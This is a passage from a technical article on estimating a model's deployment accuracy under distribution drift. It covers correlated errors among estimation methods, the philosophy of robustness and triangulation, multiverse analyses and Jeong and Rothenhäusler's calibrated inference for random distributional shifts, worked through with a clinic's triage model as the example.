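If the methods might share a blind spot, ten unanimous results of "no serious drift" are weaker evidence than one. Even when there is no serious drift, ten independent methods would all give that result only 11% of the time, so unanimity makes a shared blind spot a more likely explanation.

### Common bias and correlated errors

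When the methods produce numbers, the same problem appears in simple algebra. Write the estimate from method k as

θ̂ₖ = θ + b + eₖ

where θ is the true accuracy in deployment, b is a bias common to all the methods, and eₖ is the method's own error. The difference between any two estimates is

θ̂ⱼ − θ̂ₖ = eⱼ − eₖ

A bias shared by all the methods cancels when one estimate is subtracted from another, so it does not affect the range, the standard deviation or any other measure of disagreement. Suppose an outdated labelling guide makes the model look six points better than it is, and three methods give 76.1%, 75.8% and 76.3%. The estimates lie within half a point of each other, but the true figure is about 70%. Their spread would be the same if the shared bias were zero or minus twenty points, so an interval based on that spread cannot show the bias.

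Real errors are often partly shared. If m estimates each have variance σ², and the errors of every pair have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

Var(average) = (σ² / m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The average of m independent estimates, each with variance σ², has variance σ² / m. If every pair of estimates has correlation ρ, their average is only as precise as the average of m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. Ten estimates with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8, independent estimates. A hundred would still be equivalent to fewer than two, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ.

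An analyst cannot see this loss in the spread of the estimates, because the shared part of the errors cancels and their sample variance is, on average, σ²(1 − ρ). With ten estimates and a correlation of 0.5, an analyst who assumes independence would compute the variance of the average as 0.5σ² / 10, or 0.05σ². The true variance is 0.55σ², 11 times larger. If each estimate has a standard error of 3 points, the analyst would report a standard error of 0.7 points for the average instead of 2.2.

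| Correlation between errors | Ten estimates are worth | True variance of the average, relative to the apparent one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 times |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 2.1 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 11 times |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 91 times |

An evaluator cannot estimate the error correlation ρ from one set of estimates, because methods agree closely both when their errors are small and when their errors are strongly correlated. The evaluator also needs past cases with known answers. The clinic could treat each of its four sites in turn as the deployment population, hide that site's labels, run every method and compare the errors. Four sites would give only a rough estimate, and errors that were uncorrelated under last year's shifts may be correlated under the next one.

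### The dispute among philosophers

The philosopher William Wimsatt argued for combining methods in a 1981 essay, reprinted in *Characterizing the Robustness of Science* (Soler, Trizio and colleagues, 2012). He calls a result robust if it stays the same across several independent ways of deriving or measuring it. His argument borrows from reliability engineering. A chain of ten steps, each with a 5% chance of error, has a 40% chance of containing at least one error. If three independent chains of this kind lead to the same conclusion, the chance that all three contain an error is only 6.5%.

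That calculation requires independence, and Wimsatt warns of "illusory robustness" when it fails. His example is group selection, the idea that natural selection can act on groups of organisms as well as on individuals. In 1978 the biologist Michael Wade reviewed twelve mathematical models, almost all of which predicted that group selection would rarely matter. Wade's own experiments with flour beetles had found it to be strong under a wide range of conditions. The models differed in many ways, but each made at least three of the same five assumptions, and five models made them all. All five assumptions were unrealistic and unfavourable to group selection. The biologists who built the models included both supporters and sceptics of group selection, yet they shared many of these assumptions.

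More varied evidence doesn't always give stronger support. Many philosophers had accepted the "variety-of-evidence thesis", which holds that it does, other things being equal. In 2002 and 2003, Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published a probabilistic model in which more varied evidence sometimes gives weaker support. Their model treats an unreliable source as one that answers at random. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, replaced random sources with systematically biased ones. The thesis then held when he compared fully independent sources with fully dependent ones, but failed when he allowed degrees of independence. In that model, it failed only when sources were at least 82% likely to be unreliable. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, later found failures with sources much more likely to be reliable.

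We can apply their numbers to the clinic. Suppose the probability of a serious drift is 0.5. If there is a serious drift, each site independently has a 0.33 probability of a visible drop in accuracy. If there isn't, that probability is 0.01. One auditor checks the sites and is reliable with probability 0.75. An unreliable auditor either always reports a drop (probability 0.33) or never reports one (probability 0.67).

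If the auditor reports a drop at one site, the probability of a serious drift rises from 50% to 79%. A second report on the same site leaves it at 79%, but a second report of a drop at a different site lowers it to 67%. Even a serious drift would cause drops at both sites only 11% of the time, so the second report makes it more likely that the auditor always reports drops. That probability rises from 8% before any reports to 39% after the first and 67% after the second.

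Claveau and Grenier found such reversals in 28% of the possible parameter values when the two reports came from one source, and in 18% when they came from independent sources. Reversals occur only when the sign being tested is better at ruling out false alarms than at catching true cases. When the tested sign was held fixed, two fully independent sources always gave more support than two reports from one source. For an evaluator, this favours varying the source before varying what is measured. But in some cases in the model, making the sources more independent, though not fully so, reduces the support, and Claveau and Grenier regard the thesis as a rule of thumb at best.

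Philosophers also disagree about what independence means. *Robustness and Independent Evidence* distinguishes methods that rely on different materials, assumptions or theories from methods whose results are probabilistically independent. It argues that the first kind of independence isn't enough to justify trusting a result because the methods agree. For example, reweighting and confidence methods make different assumptions, but both can fail when the outcome for a given input changes.

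Schupbach proposes that a new method adds variety if it could rule out a rival explanation of the earlier results, and rejects definitions based on probabilistic independence. Suppose reweighting and confidence both give an estimate of 75% for the clinic's accuracy. A rival explanation is that the rule for urgency has changed and neither method can detect it. Labelling recent messages could rule that out, but a third label-free method could not. This test is easier to apply than a correlation coefficient, although Harris (2025) argues in *Robustness Reexamined* that Schupbach's account has limits when the methods are models.

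Jacob Stegenga, in the collection edited by Soler and colleagues, objects that robustness helps only when methods agree, which in practice they often don't. His example is how influenza spreads. Doctors' experience and the pattern of outbreaks pointed to close contact, mathematical models and an outbreak on a grounded aeroplane pointed to airborne transmission, and animal experiments gave mixed results. Collecting more kinds of evidence had produced the conflict, so advice to collect still more was little help. Stegenga adds that agreement can mislead too, since several ways of preparing bacteria for the electron microscope all showed a structure that biologists now consider an artefact. He asks for explicit rules for weighing and combining different kinds of evidence.

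Part of this objection applies less to drift. Accuracy estimates all come in percentage points, unlike the results of Stegenga's doctors and modellers, which were hard to put on one scale. An analyst can therefore measure how far apart the estimates are and report a wider interval, but it is still hard to tell which estimate is wrong.

Heesen, Bright and Zucker (2016), in *Vindicating methodological triangulation*, defend combining methods even when they disagree. Their model is based on how the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois estimated household incomes in Philadelphia in the 1890s. He used four doubtful methods: what families said they earned, the usual pay for their occupations, their estimates of time lost from work, and the appearance of the home. He placed a household in an income bracket when at least three methods agreed.

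Suppose there are four brackets and three independent methods, each with a 1/3 chance of picking the right bracket and a 2/9 chance of picking each wrong one. Taking the most popular answer, and breaking ties at random, gives the right bracket 29/81 of the time, or 35.8%, compared with 33.3% for always trusting one method. With enough such methods, the most popular answer is almost certain to be right. In a harder case, one method is always right and the other two guess at random, but nobody knows which is which. The most popular answer is then right 9/16 of the time, while picking a method at random gives the right answer half the time. This answers critics such as Robert Hudson, who hold that arguments for triangulation presuppose that all the methods are reliable.

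When the methods disagree, the triangulator still has to guess which one to trust. Trpin's *Against methodological gambling* proposes withholding judgement instead, and shows that this has a higher expected utility than guessing for a scientist who doesn't know which method to trust. The clinic could likewise report a wide range instead of choosing one method's estimate.

The defence by Heesen and colleagues assumes that the methods err independently and leaves correlated errors to future work. If the two guessing methods in the harder case above always make the same guess, they outvote the correct method whenever they are wrong. The triangulator's success rate then falls from 56% to 25%, below the 50% from picking a method at random. Heesen and colleagues recommend counting methods that almost always agree as one. Doing so here leaves one correct method and one guesser, which raises the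 success rate to 62.5%.

### The Event Horizon Telescope image

In 2019 the Event Horizon Telescope collaboration published the first image of a black hole's surroundings, at the centre of the galaxy M87. No other instrument had the resolution to check the image, so the collaboration had to test it mainly by varying its analysis, much like an evaluator with only one dataset. Doboszewski and Elder (2024), in *Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope*, ask whether the collaboration varied its analysis enough.

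Seven radio telescopes around the world observed M87 in April 2017. Each pair samples part of the information needed for an image. Seven telescopes form only 21 pairs, and even with the extra samples that the Earth's rotation provides, infinitely many images fit the data. Software has to fill the gaps using assumptions, and those assumptions might have produced the ring that astronomers expected to see.

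The collaboration first formed four teams and forbade them to communicate with each other. Two teams mainly used CLEAN, a traditional algorithm that builds an image out of bright points. The other two mainly used regularized maximum likelihood, which searches for an image that fits the data and has chosen properties such as smoothness. All four images showed a ring about 40 microarcseconds across that was brighter in the south. The images differed in the ring's thickness and other details.

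The collaboration then tested three programs on artificial data from four known shapes: a ring, a crescent, a disc and a pair of blobs. For the CLEAN program, only 30 of 1,008 combinations of settings recovered the shapes well enough. For the two maximum likelihood programs, 1,572 of 37,500 and 529 of 10,800 did. The collaboration applied the best settings for each program to the real data. It then blurred the sharper images to match the CLEAN image and averaged the three, losing detail that only some of the programs supported.

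The artificial data also showed that the programs gave different images when the sources differed. Philosophers call this check discriminant validation. Without it, two programs might agree because both draw rings from any data. Drift estimators need the same check, because a method that returns about 80% whatever happens to the model will often agree with others by accident. The clinic can identify such methods by changing the mix of old labelled messages in known ways and running each method on them.

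The three programs are only partly independent, because two of them take the same general approach and all three make the same assumption about the total brightness of the region. They also start from the same recordings, so an error in them would act like the common bias b. The collaboration checked for such errors separately, by leaving out telescopes, simulating calibration errors and comparing four days of observations. Doboszewski and Elder argue that CLEAN and maximum likelihood have so little in common that a shared numerical artefact is very unlikely to explain the ring. Their argument gives good reason to trust the ring's broad shape, but less reason to trust its finer features.

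Weinstein, drawing on the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, objects that agreement among rival algorithms is uninformative because at most one of them can be correct. Doboszewski and Elder reply that imaging algorithms are tools, and that several tools can work well at once. This reply applies only partly to drift estimators. Corrections for covariate shift and label shift make assumptions that generally cannot both be exactly true. Both may still be close enough to give useful estimates, but the evaluator has to check whether they are.

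The BICEP2 experiment shows the risk of relying on one assumption. Its researchers used a model of dust to subtract the dust's contribution from their signal, then announced that they had detected gravitational waves from the early universe. Data from the Planck satellite in the same year showed that the model was wrong and that dust could account for the entire signal.

### Many analyses of one dataset

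In a multiverse analysis, a researcher runs every reasonable combination of analysis choices on a single dataset and reports the spread of the results. Twenty optional control variables alone give 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. These are not a million independent methods, because they all use the same data and measurements.

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 AI agents the same stock-market data and six questions. For yearly growth in trading volume, the middle half of the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points. One choice, whether to count dollars or shares, explained 95% of the variance. Among agents that made the same choice, the middle half spanned at most 0.25 points, so the 150 analyses produced roughly two answers. Dollars and shares also measure different things, since dollar volume rises with the share price even if people trade the same number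 of shares.

Written reviews by other AI agents barely changed the spread. The spread shrank sharply when the agents saw the five top-rated reports, and Gao and Xiao attribute this mostly to imitation. Agreement through imitation adds no evidence beyond the reports the agents copied.

*A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (Okubo, 2026) concentrates on analyses that answer different questions. Suppose an update to the clinic's app has led patients to write shorter messages, and accuracy has fallen from 82% to 74.5% for that reason alone. An analyst who adjusts for length finds no drop, because accuracy on messages of any given length is unchanged, while one who doesn't adjust finds a drop of 7.5 points. Both are right, but only the unadjusted figure is the change in overall accuracy. Averaging the two results gives a drop of 3.75 points, which answers neither question.

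Okubo proposes writing down rival assumptions about cause and effect, working out which controls each one permits, and reporting the results separately. He applied this method to the wage premium for union members in the United States. The premium was positive and statistically significant under each of six causal accounts that allowed an estimate. It looked fragile in the pooled multiverse, where one estimate in five was negative and the average estimate was only 1.05 times its total standard error, below the conventional threshold of 2. Much of this apparent fragility came from not knowing whether a worker's occupation affects union membership or results from it. Under a seventh account, in which occupation does both, no set of controls in the data could identify the premium.

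The same procedure does not always support the original finding. When Okubo re-examined a claim that hurricanes with female names kill more people, the effect was weak under every causal account. In a study of job training, estimates ranged from a loss of about $8,500 to a gain of $1,700. The negative estimates came from analyses that ignored participants' earlier earnings, and no causal account in the literature Okubo cites would justify ignoring them. Excluding unsuitable analyses can remove most of a multiverse. Okubo reports that when the sociologist Katrin Auspurg applied explicit rules to one set of 92,160 specifications, only 1,152 passed.

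A single dataset can sometimes contain separate evidence. Jeong and Rothenhäusler cite the statistician Paul Rosenbaum among those who recommend independent lines of evidence. Rosenbaum's "evidence factors" are tests of one hypothesis that are vulnerable to different biases and would be nearly independent if the hypothesis were true.

For example, the clinic might test the hypothesis that a new intake form has no effect on accuracy. It could compare messages from patients who did and didn't use the form, but this would mislead if patients with complicated problems preferred the form. It could also compare patients who used a long version of the form with patients who used a short one. Patients' choice of whether to use the form would not bias that comparison, but differences between the sites that offered each version might. Suppose the p-values are 0.04 and 0.06. If both comparisons are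 unbiased, Fisher's method combines them into a p-value of 0.017. If the clinic assumes only that at least one is unbiased, it can use the larger value, 0.06. Ten regressions with slightly different controls would not allow either calculation, because their p-values would rise and fall together.

### A procedure for choosing methods

1. State the quantity and the target distribution, and exclude any analysis that answers a different question.
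2. List what each method assumes about the data, the labels, the model and the kind of shift.
3. Mark every assumption that two or more methods share.
4. Drop near-duplicates, meaning methods with the same assumptions or with errors that moved together on past labelled cases.
5. For each remaining shared assumption, add a method that does not need it, or test the assumption directly.
6. Fix the set of methods, and the rule for combining them, before seeing any results.

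The clinic might start with seven candidates. The last one uses medical records to check whether patients turned out to need urgent care.

| Candidate method | Needs the outcome given the input to be unchanged | Needs the labelling guide to be right | Its own main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting by counts of message types | Yes | Yes | Misses features that it doesn't count |
| Reweighting with a classifier | Yes | Yes | Unstable when some weights are large |
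| Difference of confidences | Yes | Yes | Confidence may not fall as accuracy does |
| Average thresholded confidence | Yes | Yes | Same as above |
| Agreement with an outside model | Yes | Yes | Errors that both models make |
| Labels on 200 recent messages | No | Yes | Small sample |
| Patients' later medical records | No | No | Some patients seek care elsewhere |

The two reweighting methods are near-duplicates, as are the two confidence methods. Agreement with an outside model is a borderline case. FRAP, the version described earlier, relies mostly on the tested model's own confidence, so the clinic could reasonably group it with the confidence methods. Two language models used as judges may also be near-duplicates, since they may have learned the same mistakes.

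This leaves four methods: one kind of reweighting, one confidence method, the recent labels and the medical records. If reweighting and confidence agree, a conditional shift could still have misled both. If the recent labels also agree, a large conditional shift becomes unlikely, but all three methods still depend on the labelling guide. Only the medical records can be used to check the guide. If they are too incomplete to use, the clinic can ask outside doctors to relabel a sample without seeing the guide. This tests the guide directly but adds no new estimate of accuracy.

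Fixing the set of methods in advance matters because it is easy to find two that agree once the estimates are known. Suppose ten methods have independent errors with a standard deviation of 3 points. Two methods chosen beforehand will give estimates within one point of each other about 19% of the time. Among all ten, at least one pair will almost certainly be that close, and an analyst who reports only that pair will seem to have strong confirmation. Gao and Xiao guard against this in a system that uses four agents to check published studies. The first lists the possible choices, the second rejects invalid ones before any estimate exists, the third runs every remaining combination, and the fourth reviews the work before anyone reads the results. The clinic needs only a dated list of its four methods and a commitment to report all four estimates.

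## Turning disagreement between estimates into an interval

Even well-chosen methods will produce different estimates. If four estimates of the model's accuracy range from 75% to 84%, the clinic's staff need to know how far the average of the four may be from accuracy in deployment. The usual standard errors don't measure this, because they cover only sampling uncertainty. Jeong and Rothenhäusler's calibrated inference procedure (final version October 2025) compares the disagreement between the estimates with the disagreement that sampling alone would produce, and scales the interval accordingly. The procedure is valid if the shift is random in a specific sense.

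### The random-shift model

Divide all possible cases, here messages together with their right answers, into m small cells that are equally probable under P. Each cell has probability 1/m. Now give each cell k a positive random weight Wₖ, drawn independently and from the same distribution for every cell. The sampling distribution is

P′(cell k) = (1/m) × Wₖ / W̄

where W̄ is the average weight, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Within a cell, nothing changes. The evaluator then draws n cases from P′. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024), which applies the model to findings carried from one population to another, describes the shift as many small pieces of the distribution moving up and down at random.

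The cells and weights describe how P′ came to differ from P, and nobody has to construct the cells or observe the weights. In Jeong and Rothenhäusler's example of a clinical trial run in 2022, that year's flu, the local population and many other conditions affected who took part and how they fared. Each condition had a definite cause, but there were so many conditions, most of them unmeasured, that their combined effect may be as unpredictable as a random draw.

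Let ψ be any numerical function of a case, such as 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. Jeong and Rothenhäusler prove a central limit theorem for its average, in a setting where n and m grow in proportion. Over repeated draws of both the weights and the cases, the average of ψ in the sample is approximately normal around its true average under P, with variance

(δ²/n) × Var(ψ)

δ² ≈ 1 + n × δ_dist², with δ_dist² = Var(W) / (m × E[W]²)

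Var(ψ) is the variance of ψ under P. If there is no shift, the variance inflation factor δ² is 1 and the formula is the textbook one.

Suppose there are 400 cells, and each weight is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chances. The weights have mean 1 and variance 0.25, so δ_dist² is 0.25 / 400, or 0.000625. With 1,600 messages, δ² is 2, and the standard error of an accuracy of 82% rises from 0.96 to 1.36 points. Further labelling reduces only the sampling part of that error:

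| Evaluation messages | δ² | Usual standard error | Standard error including the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 2 | 0.96 points | 1.36 points |
| 16,000 | 11 | 0.30 points | 1.01 points |
| 160,000 | 101 | 0.10 points | 0.97 points |

The shift is equally strong in every row. δ² grows because it measures the total variance relative to the sampling variance, which is shrinking.

The same theorem applies to other flaws in data collection. Suppose the 1,600 messages came from only 400 patients, each of whom writes nearly the same message every time, and nobody recorded who wrote each one. If each message is equally likely to come from any of the 400, then δ² is 1 + 1,600/400, or 5.

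Jeong and Rothenhäusler intend the model for the error that remains after an analyst has dealt with known biases. The clinic knows that short messages have become more common, so it should reweight for length first and then use calibrated inference for the remaining drift.

### Why one number governs every average

The useful feature of the theorem is that δ² is the same for every function ψ. To see why, ignore sampling error and let the weights have mean 1. Write ψₖ for the average of ψ in cell k and ψ̄ for its average over all cells. The shift then moves the average of ψ by approximately

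(1/m) Σ (Wₖ − 1)(ψₖ − ψ̄)

The weights are independent and have the same variance, so the variance of this sum is

(Var(W)/m) × (1/m) Σ (ψₖ − ψ̄)² ≈ δ_dist² × Var(ψ)

The shift typically moves the average of any function ψ by the same fraction of ψ's standard deviation, whether ψ depends on a message's length, its topic or the right answer, because no cell is more likely than another to gain or lose weight. In the example, that fraction is δ_dist = 0.025. Accuracy has a standard deviation of 38 points per message, so the shift typically moves it by about 0.96 points. If 10% of messages are urgent, the shift typically moves that share by 0.75 points. An evaluator who can measure the inflation in another quantity therefore also knows it for accuracy.

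The model also allows conditional shift, because its cells divide up inputs and outcomes together. *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts* (Jeong and Rothenhäusler, 2024) shows that the variance of the movement in a group's average is δ_dist² times the variance within the group, divided by the group's share of the population. For urgent messages, with a share of 10% and an accuracy of 55%, the typical movement is 3.9 points, about four times that of overall accuracy. Unlike reweighting, calibrated inference accounts for conditional shift, but only when the shift has no preferred direction.

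Any symmetric random model would have given the same formula. Jeong and Rothenhäusler prove this from two conditions. Events with the same probability under P must vary equally under the shift, and events with a probability close to zero must vary very little. Every average then has a shift variance of δ_dist² × Var(ψ), for a single constant δ_dist². The first condition, symmetry, is strong. If half of all messages are short and half arrive in an even-numbered minute, the share of short messages must vary no more than the share from even-numbered minutes. Ordinary inference makes the even stronger assumption that neither share drifts at all, but a systematic shift violates both assumptions.

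### Why the usual standard error misses the shift

The usual standard error is the spread of individual cases in the sample divided by √n. A random shift hardly affects that spread. Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann show that the sample variance is too small by a fraction of only δ²/n on average, which is about 0.1% in the clinic's example.

The mistake is treating the cases as independent draws from P when they all come from the same P′. If P′ happens to contain too many easy messages, every message in the sample is slightly more likely to be easy. Over repeated shifts, any two cases therefore have a correlation of δ_dist². The formula for the variance of correlated estimates also applies to correlated cases, and with ρ = 0.000625 and 1,600 cases, the factor 1 + (n − 1)ρ is almost exactly 2.

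This correlation leaves no trace in the spread of a single sample, because it moves all the cases together. Jeong and Rothenhäusler warn that the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, misses the shift as well. If the random-shift model holds, the usual 95% interval has the following coverage:

| δ² | Coverage of the usual 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 1.5 | 89% |
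| 4 | 67% |
| 4.9 | 62% |
| 15 | 39% |

### The data that suggested the model

Two of the values in that table, 1.5 and 4.9, come from real data. Jeong and Rothenhäusler began with a psychology experiment on pain as "social glue", which one team had replicated twice with the same protocol. For each of 180 averages of participants' characteristics in the treatment and control groups, they computed the standardized difference between the two replications. If both samples had come from the same distribution, each difference would have followed a standard normal distribution.

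They then plotted the sorted differences against the values expected from a standard normal distribution. In such a plot, normally distributed data fall on a straight line whose slope is their standard deviation. The differences fell on a line, but it was steeper than expected without a shift, with an estimated δ² of 1.5. The second test compared gene activity in the liver with that in other tissues, using the products of 1,000 random pairs of genes. The points again fell on a line, this time with a δ² of 4.9. Data simulated from the random-shift model with these values gave very similar plots.

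Later data fit the random-shift model less consistently. Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift*, compared daily sales at one store with sales at nine others and found roughly straight, steepened lines. They also compared survey data on lead in Americans' blood from different years. Some pairs of years showed little shift, while others, such as 1999 and 2017, gave a pronounced S-curve, which the model does not predict. An evaluator therefore cannot assume the model fits a new dataset without checking.

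### Measuring δ from disagreement

So far the theorem concerns averages, but most common estimators behave like averages in large samples. For an estimator θ̂ₖ that would converge to θₖ with unlimited data from P,

θ̂ₖ − θₖ ≈ (1/n) Σ φₖ(Dᵢ)

where Dᵢ is case i and φₖ is the influence function, which gives how much each case moves the estimate. For plain accuracy, φ is 1 − θ for a right answer and −θ for a wrong one. For accuracy at a site that supplies a quarter of the messages, φ is four times as large for messages from that site and zero for all others. For a regression coefficient, φ depends on the case's covariates and on how far its outcome lies from the fitted line.

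The theorem then applies to every estimator, with the same δ². It also applies to the difference between two estimators, since that is an average of φⱼ − φₖ. To use this, Jeong and Rothenhäusler need the agreement assumption: θₖ must equal the true value θ₀ for every k, so that all the estimators would give the same correct answer with unlimited data from P. Any difference between them must then come from sampling or from the shift, and

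Var(θ̂ⱼ − θ̂ₖ) ≈ δ² × Var(φⱼ − φₖ) / n

An analyst can estimate everything on the right except δ² from the sample itself. Dividing the squared difference between two estimates by its expected value without a shift gives an estimate of δ²:

δ̂² = n(θ̂ⱼ − θ̂ₖ)² / Var(φⱼ − φₖ)

Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann average this ratio, which measures relative disagreement, over all pairs of estimators. Suppose two estimates differ by two points and each has a standard error of one point. If they are uncorrelated, their expected squared difference without a shift is 2, so δ̂² is 4/2, or 2, which is unremarkable. If their correlation is 0.98, the expected squared difference is 0.04 and δ̂² is 100. A two-point gap is therefore much more alarming when the methods use the data in almost the same way.

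The evaluator needed past cases with known answers to learn how strongly the methods' errors were correlated. The random-shift model replaces that evidence with an assumption, which implies that errors from the shift have the same correlations as errors from sampling. The evaluator can compute those correlations from the influence functions. If the assumption is wrong, the evaluator will misjudge how much independent evidence the estimates contain.

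A random-effects model, the standard tool for combining studies, would also require information about how the biases are related. In an earlier version of their paper, Jeong and Rothenhäusler recommend such a model when the analyst has enough background knowledge to specify that relationship. They offer their own method for cases where the analyst lacks that knowledge.

The agreement assumption also needs background knowledge. In a causal study, for example, an analyst may know which variables a regression must adjust for and which are optional. Regressions with different optional variables then estimate the same effect. Other analysts may have several instruments, or reason to believe an effect is the same across subgroups.

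### The algorithm

The inputs are K estimates from one dataset and their estimated influence functions.

1. If the estimates are correlated, replace them with uncorrelated combinations. Take Σ̂, the estimated covariance matrix of the estimates, compute Σ̂^(−1/2), and divide each row by its sum. Multiplying the estimates by the resulting matrix gives K new ones. The entries in each row add up to 1, so the new estimates still have θ₀ as their target. Transform the influence functions in the same way.
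2. Give each estimate a weight αₖ proportional to 1 / Var(φₖ), so that the weights add up to 1.
3. Compute the weighted average, θ̂_W = Σ αₖθ̂ₖ.
4. Compute the weighted between-estimator variance, σ̂²_bet = Σ αₖ(θ̂ₖ − θ̂_W)².
5. Report θ̂_W ± t × σ̂_bet / √(K − 1), where t is the 97.5% quantile of the t distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom.

For example, suppose two estimates of 78% and 82% have equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5. The first step turns them into 1.366 × 78 − 0.366 × 82 = 76.5% and 1.366 × 82 − 0.366 × 78 = 83.5%. The gap grows from 4 points to 6.9 because correlated estimates tend to be closer together than independent ones.

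The interval does not use a separate estimate of δ. A stronger random shift increases the error of the average and the typical distance between the estimates by the same factor, so δ cancels from their ratio. That ratio follows a t distribution for the same reason as in the ordinary t test, with estimators in place of observations. Jeong and Rothenhäusler prove that, for fixed K and growing n, the interval's coverage of θ₀ approaches 95%. This coverage is over repeated draws of both the shift and the sample, and is not guaranteed for any particular shift.

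Now suppose the clinic's staff know of no specific change in the messages but doubt that the archive matches deployment exactly. They label 6,400 archived messages, 1,600 from each of the four sites, and have good reason to think that the model should be equally accurate at all four. The estimates are 78%, 84%, 81% and 75%, each with a standard error of about one point. They are uncorrelated, because no message counts towards two of them, so step 1 changes nothing. With equal weights of 1/4:

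θ̂_W = (78 + 84 + 81 + 75) / 4 = 79.5

σ̂²_bet = (1.5² + 4.5² + 1.5² + 4.5²) / 4 = 11.25

The t quantile with 3 degrees of freedom is 3.18, so the margin is 3.18 × √11.25 / √3, or 6.2 points. The calibrated interval runs from 73.3% to 85.7%. The usual interval for an average of four independent estimates would be 79.5 ± 1.0.

Dividing the sum of squared deviations by K − 1 and by the squared standard error gives an estimate of δ² from the same numbers, 45 / 3 / 1² = 15. Without shift, four estimates would disagree this much in about one in a billion samples. But four estimates are too few to estimate δ² precisely, and its 95% interval runs from about 5 to 209. Multiplying the usual margin by √15 would give ± 3.8 points, but that treats the estimate of 15 as exact. The t quantile accounts for the uncertainty in that estimate.

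Jeong and Rothenhäusler also print a shorter formula for uncorrelated estimates with equal variances. It defines σ̂²_bet with a divisor of K − 1 and then divides σ̂_bet by √(K − 1), where √K would be correct. In this example it would give ± 7.1 points instead of 6.2. The resulting interval is always too wide, by 41% with two estimators and by very little when K is large. The five steps above follow the paper's main theorem, which does not have this error.

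### Weighing the archive against recent labels

The theorem applies to estimators that all use one dataset and so undergo the same shift. It doesn't cover the clinic's 200 recent labels, because they come from deployment, where δ is 1. But the clinic can still use the estimated strength of the shift to combine them with the archive.

The archive's average has a variance proportional to 1/n + δ_dist², while the variance of an average of r recent labels is proportional to 1/r. Weighting each by the inverse of its variance, the recent labels should get a weight of

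(1/n + δ_dist²) / (1/n + δ_dist² + 1/r)

In the example, δ_dist² is (15 − 1) / 6,400, or 0.0022. With 6,400 archived messages and 200 recent ones, the recent labels get 32% of the weight, compared with 3% if the analyst ignored the shift.

Zhang and Rothenhäusler use the same formula to decide how far to update a predictor trained on one population using summary statistics from another. They tested it on 15 pairs of years at least a decade apart in the lead survey. With summaries from 800 people in the later population, the average squared error fell from 0.107 without an update to 0.083 with an update that ignored the shift, and to 0.074 with one that allowed for it. With summaries from only ten people, the figures were 0.107, 0.106 and 0.085. They measured the shift from the summaries instead of from several estimators, so the results don't test calibrated intervals, but they do suggest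 that a rough estimate of the shift's strength can be useful even when the random-shift model fits the data only partly.

### Simulations and software

Jeong and Rothenhäusler tested the intervals on simulated data in which one variable affects an outcome and a second variable confounds the relationship. They built six estimators of the same target by adjusting for the confounder in every regression and varying which of three optional variables were also included. They used samples of 200, 500 and 1,000 cases, with shifts that put δ² between about 1.2 and 11, and simulated 1,000 datasets for each combination.

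Calibrated intervals had much better coverage than ordinary ones, especially for large samples and strong shifts. Some were also shorter, because they pool six regressions instead of using one. When Jeong and Rothenhäusler added two more regressions, some of the eight estimators became highly correlated and coverage fell slightly below 95%.

The guide to Jeong and Rothenhäusler's R package, calinf, has a similar example with eight regressions, 500 cases and a true δ of 2. Across 1,000 simulated datasets, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true effect 66.9% of the time, and calibrated intervals contained it 94.2% of the time. The theorem predicts almost the same coverage for ordinary intervals, 67%, when δ² = 4.

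Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann ran the package on a single dataset of 100 cases, again with a true δ of 2, and got an estimate of 2.38. They then set the true effect to zero and repeated the analysis 1,000 times. More than 40% of the ordinary p-values were below 0.1, when only 10% should have been. The calibrated p-values were much closer to uniform, but not perfectly uniform.

All these simulations drew the shift from the model the method assumes. They show that the mathematics works in samples of realistic size, but they are not evidence that real shifts are random.

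On real data, Jeong and Rothenhäusler tested stability instead of coverage. They repeatedly split the records of 649 Portuguese school students into two halves and, in each half, ranked seven characteristics by their association with final grades. When an analyst picked one of ten regressions at random, the same characteristic came first in both halves 10% of the time, slightly below the 14% expected from guessing. Calibrated inference over all ten regressions raised this to 21%. The improvement comes partly from averaging over regressions, and a stable ranking could still be wrong.

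Users of calinf may not be running the published algorithm. In the 2022 release, the source file *distributional uncertainty* takes a plain average of the estimates and computes p-values from a normal distribution, leaving out the published algorithm's decorrelation, inverse-variance weights and t quantile. In a code comment, the developer calls it a prototype and says they had not tested its coverage extensively. For a handful of correlated estimators, the published steps are safer and take only a few lines of code.

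### Too few estimators, or too many alike

With few estimators, the interval must allow for a very uncertain estimate of the shift. The t quantile does this, at a high price for two or three estimators:

| Number of estimators | t quantile | Coverage if the analyst used 1.96 instead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 70% |
| 3 | 4.30 | 81% |
| 4 | 3.18 | 86% |
| 6 | 2.57 | 89% |
| 10 | 2.26 | 92% |
| 20 | 2.09 | 94% |

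Adding estimators may not help, because those that are easy to add are often near-copies of the ones the analyst already has. Near-copies have almost the same influence function, so their expected disagreement, which the method has to divide by, is close to zero.

For two estimates with equal standard errors and a correlation of ρ, the decorrelation step multiplies the gap between them by √((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)). A gap of 0.4 points becomes 4.0 points at a correlation of 0.98 and 5.6 points at 0.99, so an error of 0.01 in the estimated correlation changes the width of the interval by about 40%. If two estimators are identical, the covariance matrix has no inverse and the calculation fails. Dropping near-duplicates beforehand avoids most of these problems.

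### Estimates of δ below 1

In the model, δ² is at least 1 because a random shift only adds variance, but its estimate δ̂² can be lower. With no shift and four uncorrelated estimators, δ̂² falls below 1 in 61% of samples.

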